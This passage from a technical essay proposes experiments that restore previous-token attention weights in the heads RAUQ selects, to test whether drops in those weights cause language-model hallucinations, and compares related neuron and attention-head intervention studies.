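If the attention weights at a position are 0.60, 0.04, 0.26 and 0.10, and the third, on the previous token, should be 0.76, the other three are multiplied by 0.24 / 0.74, or about 0.32. The new weights are 0.19, 0.01, 0.76 and 0.03, which sum to 1 apart from rounding. The model then continues with these weights. If the drop contributes to errors, this change should correct some wrong answers.

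When to make the edit depends on which attention weight RAUQ measures. If it measures the weight from "falcon" to "a", one would hold that weight at its usual value throughout the answer and count the errors that come after "falcon". If it measures the weight from "a" to itself, one would correct the weight during the pass that chooses "falcon".

Several controls would make the result easier to interpret. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), a study of individual neurons associated with invented references, turns the neurons down to see whether errors become rarer, turns them up to see whether errors become more frequent, and repeats the procedure with randomly chosen neurons. It also checks the output format, which remained correct in at least 97% of cases under every condition. For attention, the equivalent of turning the neurons up would be lowering the weight in correct answers to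 see whether they become wrong. A null result would also need careful interpretation, because other heads can compensate for a change in one. Editing the selected heads in all 13 layers at once would reduce that risk.

Recording probabilities as well as finished answers would also help, because an edit can make "gloves" more likely without making it the most likely word. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) measures something similar in models that process images and text. When the image and text conflict, it replaces one head's output with the output from a run without the conflict, then records how much the model's preference for the false answer over the true one changes. It averages this change over 256 examples to classify each head as driving or resisting hallucination. This tests the head's causal role, but it replaces the entire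 output and so doesn't separate the effect of the attention weights from that of the value vectors.

Other work on images changes the attention weights directly. *Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2025) reports that raising attention to the image reduced hallucinated objects, as did suppressing attention to the text. Attention weights can therefore have a causal effect on hallucination. This result may not extend to previous-token attention, because a preceding token such as "a" rarely contains evidence for the right answer, whereas the image does.

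*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) covers many methods of this general type, including edits that change which tokens contribute to a head's output. No known published experiment restores the weight in RAUQ's selected heads, or in previous-token heads at factual errors, though one may exist. Binkowski and colleagues propose a related experiment, which would switch off heads or discourage sinks and check whether this makes hallucinations rarer without harming the model's other abilities.

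There is some reason to expect previous-token heads to have only a small effect on recalled facts. These heads record which token came before, and a clearer record that "falcon" followed "a" would hardly help the model recall what Henry is holding. An effect is more plausible when the model has to copy something, but the induction circuit relies mainly on the record stored at the earlier occurrence. When the model copies a name or number from a source document, that occurrence is in the prompt. A fall in attention within the answer would matter most if the model later repeated part of its own answer and needed the record stored there to continue correctly.
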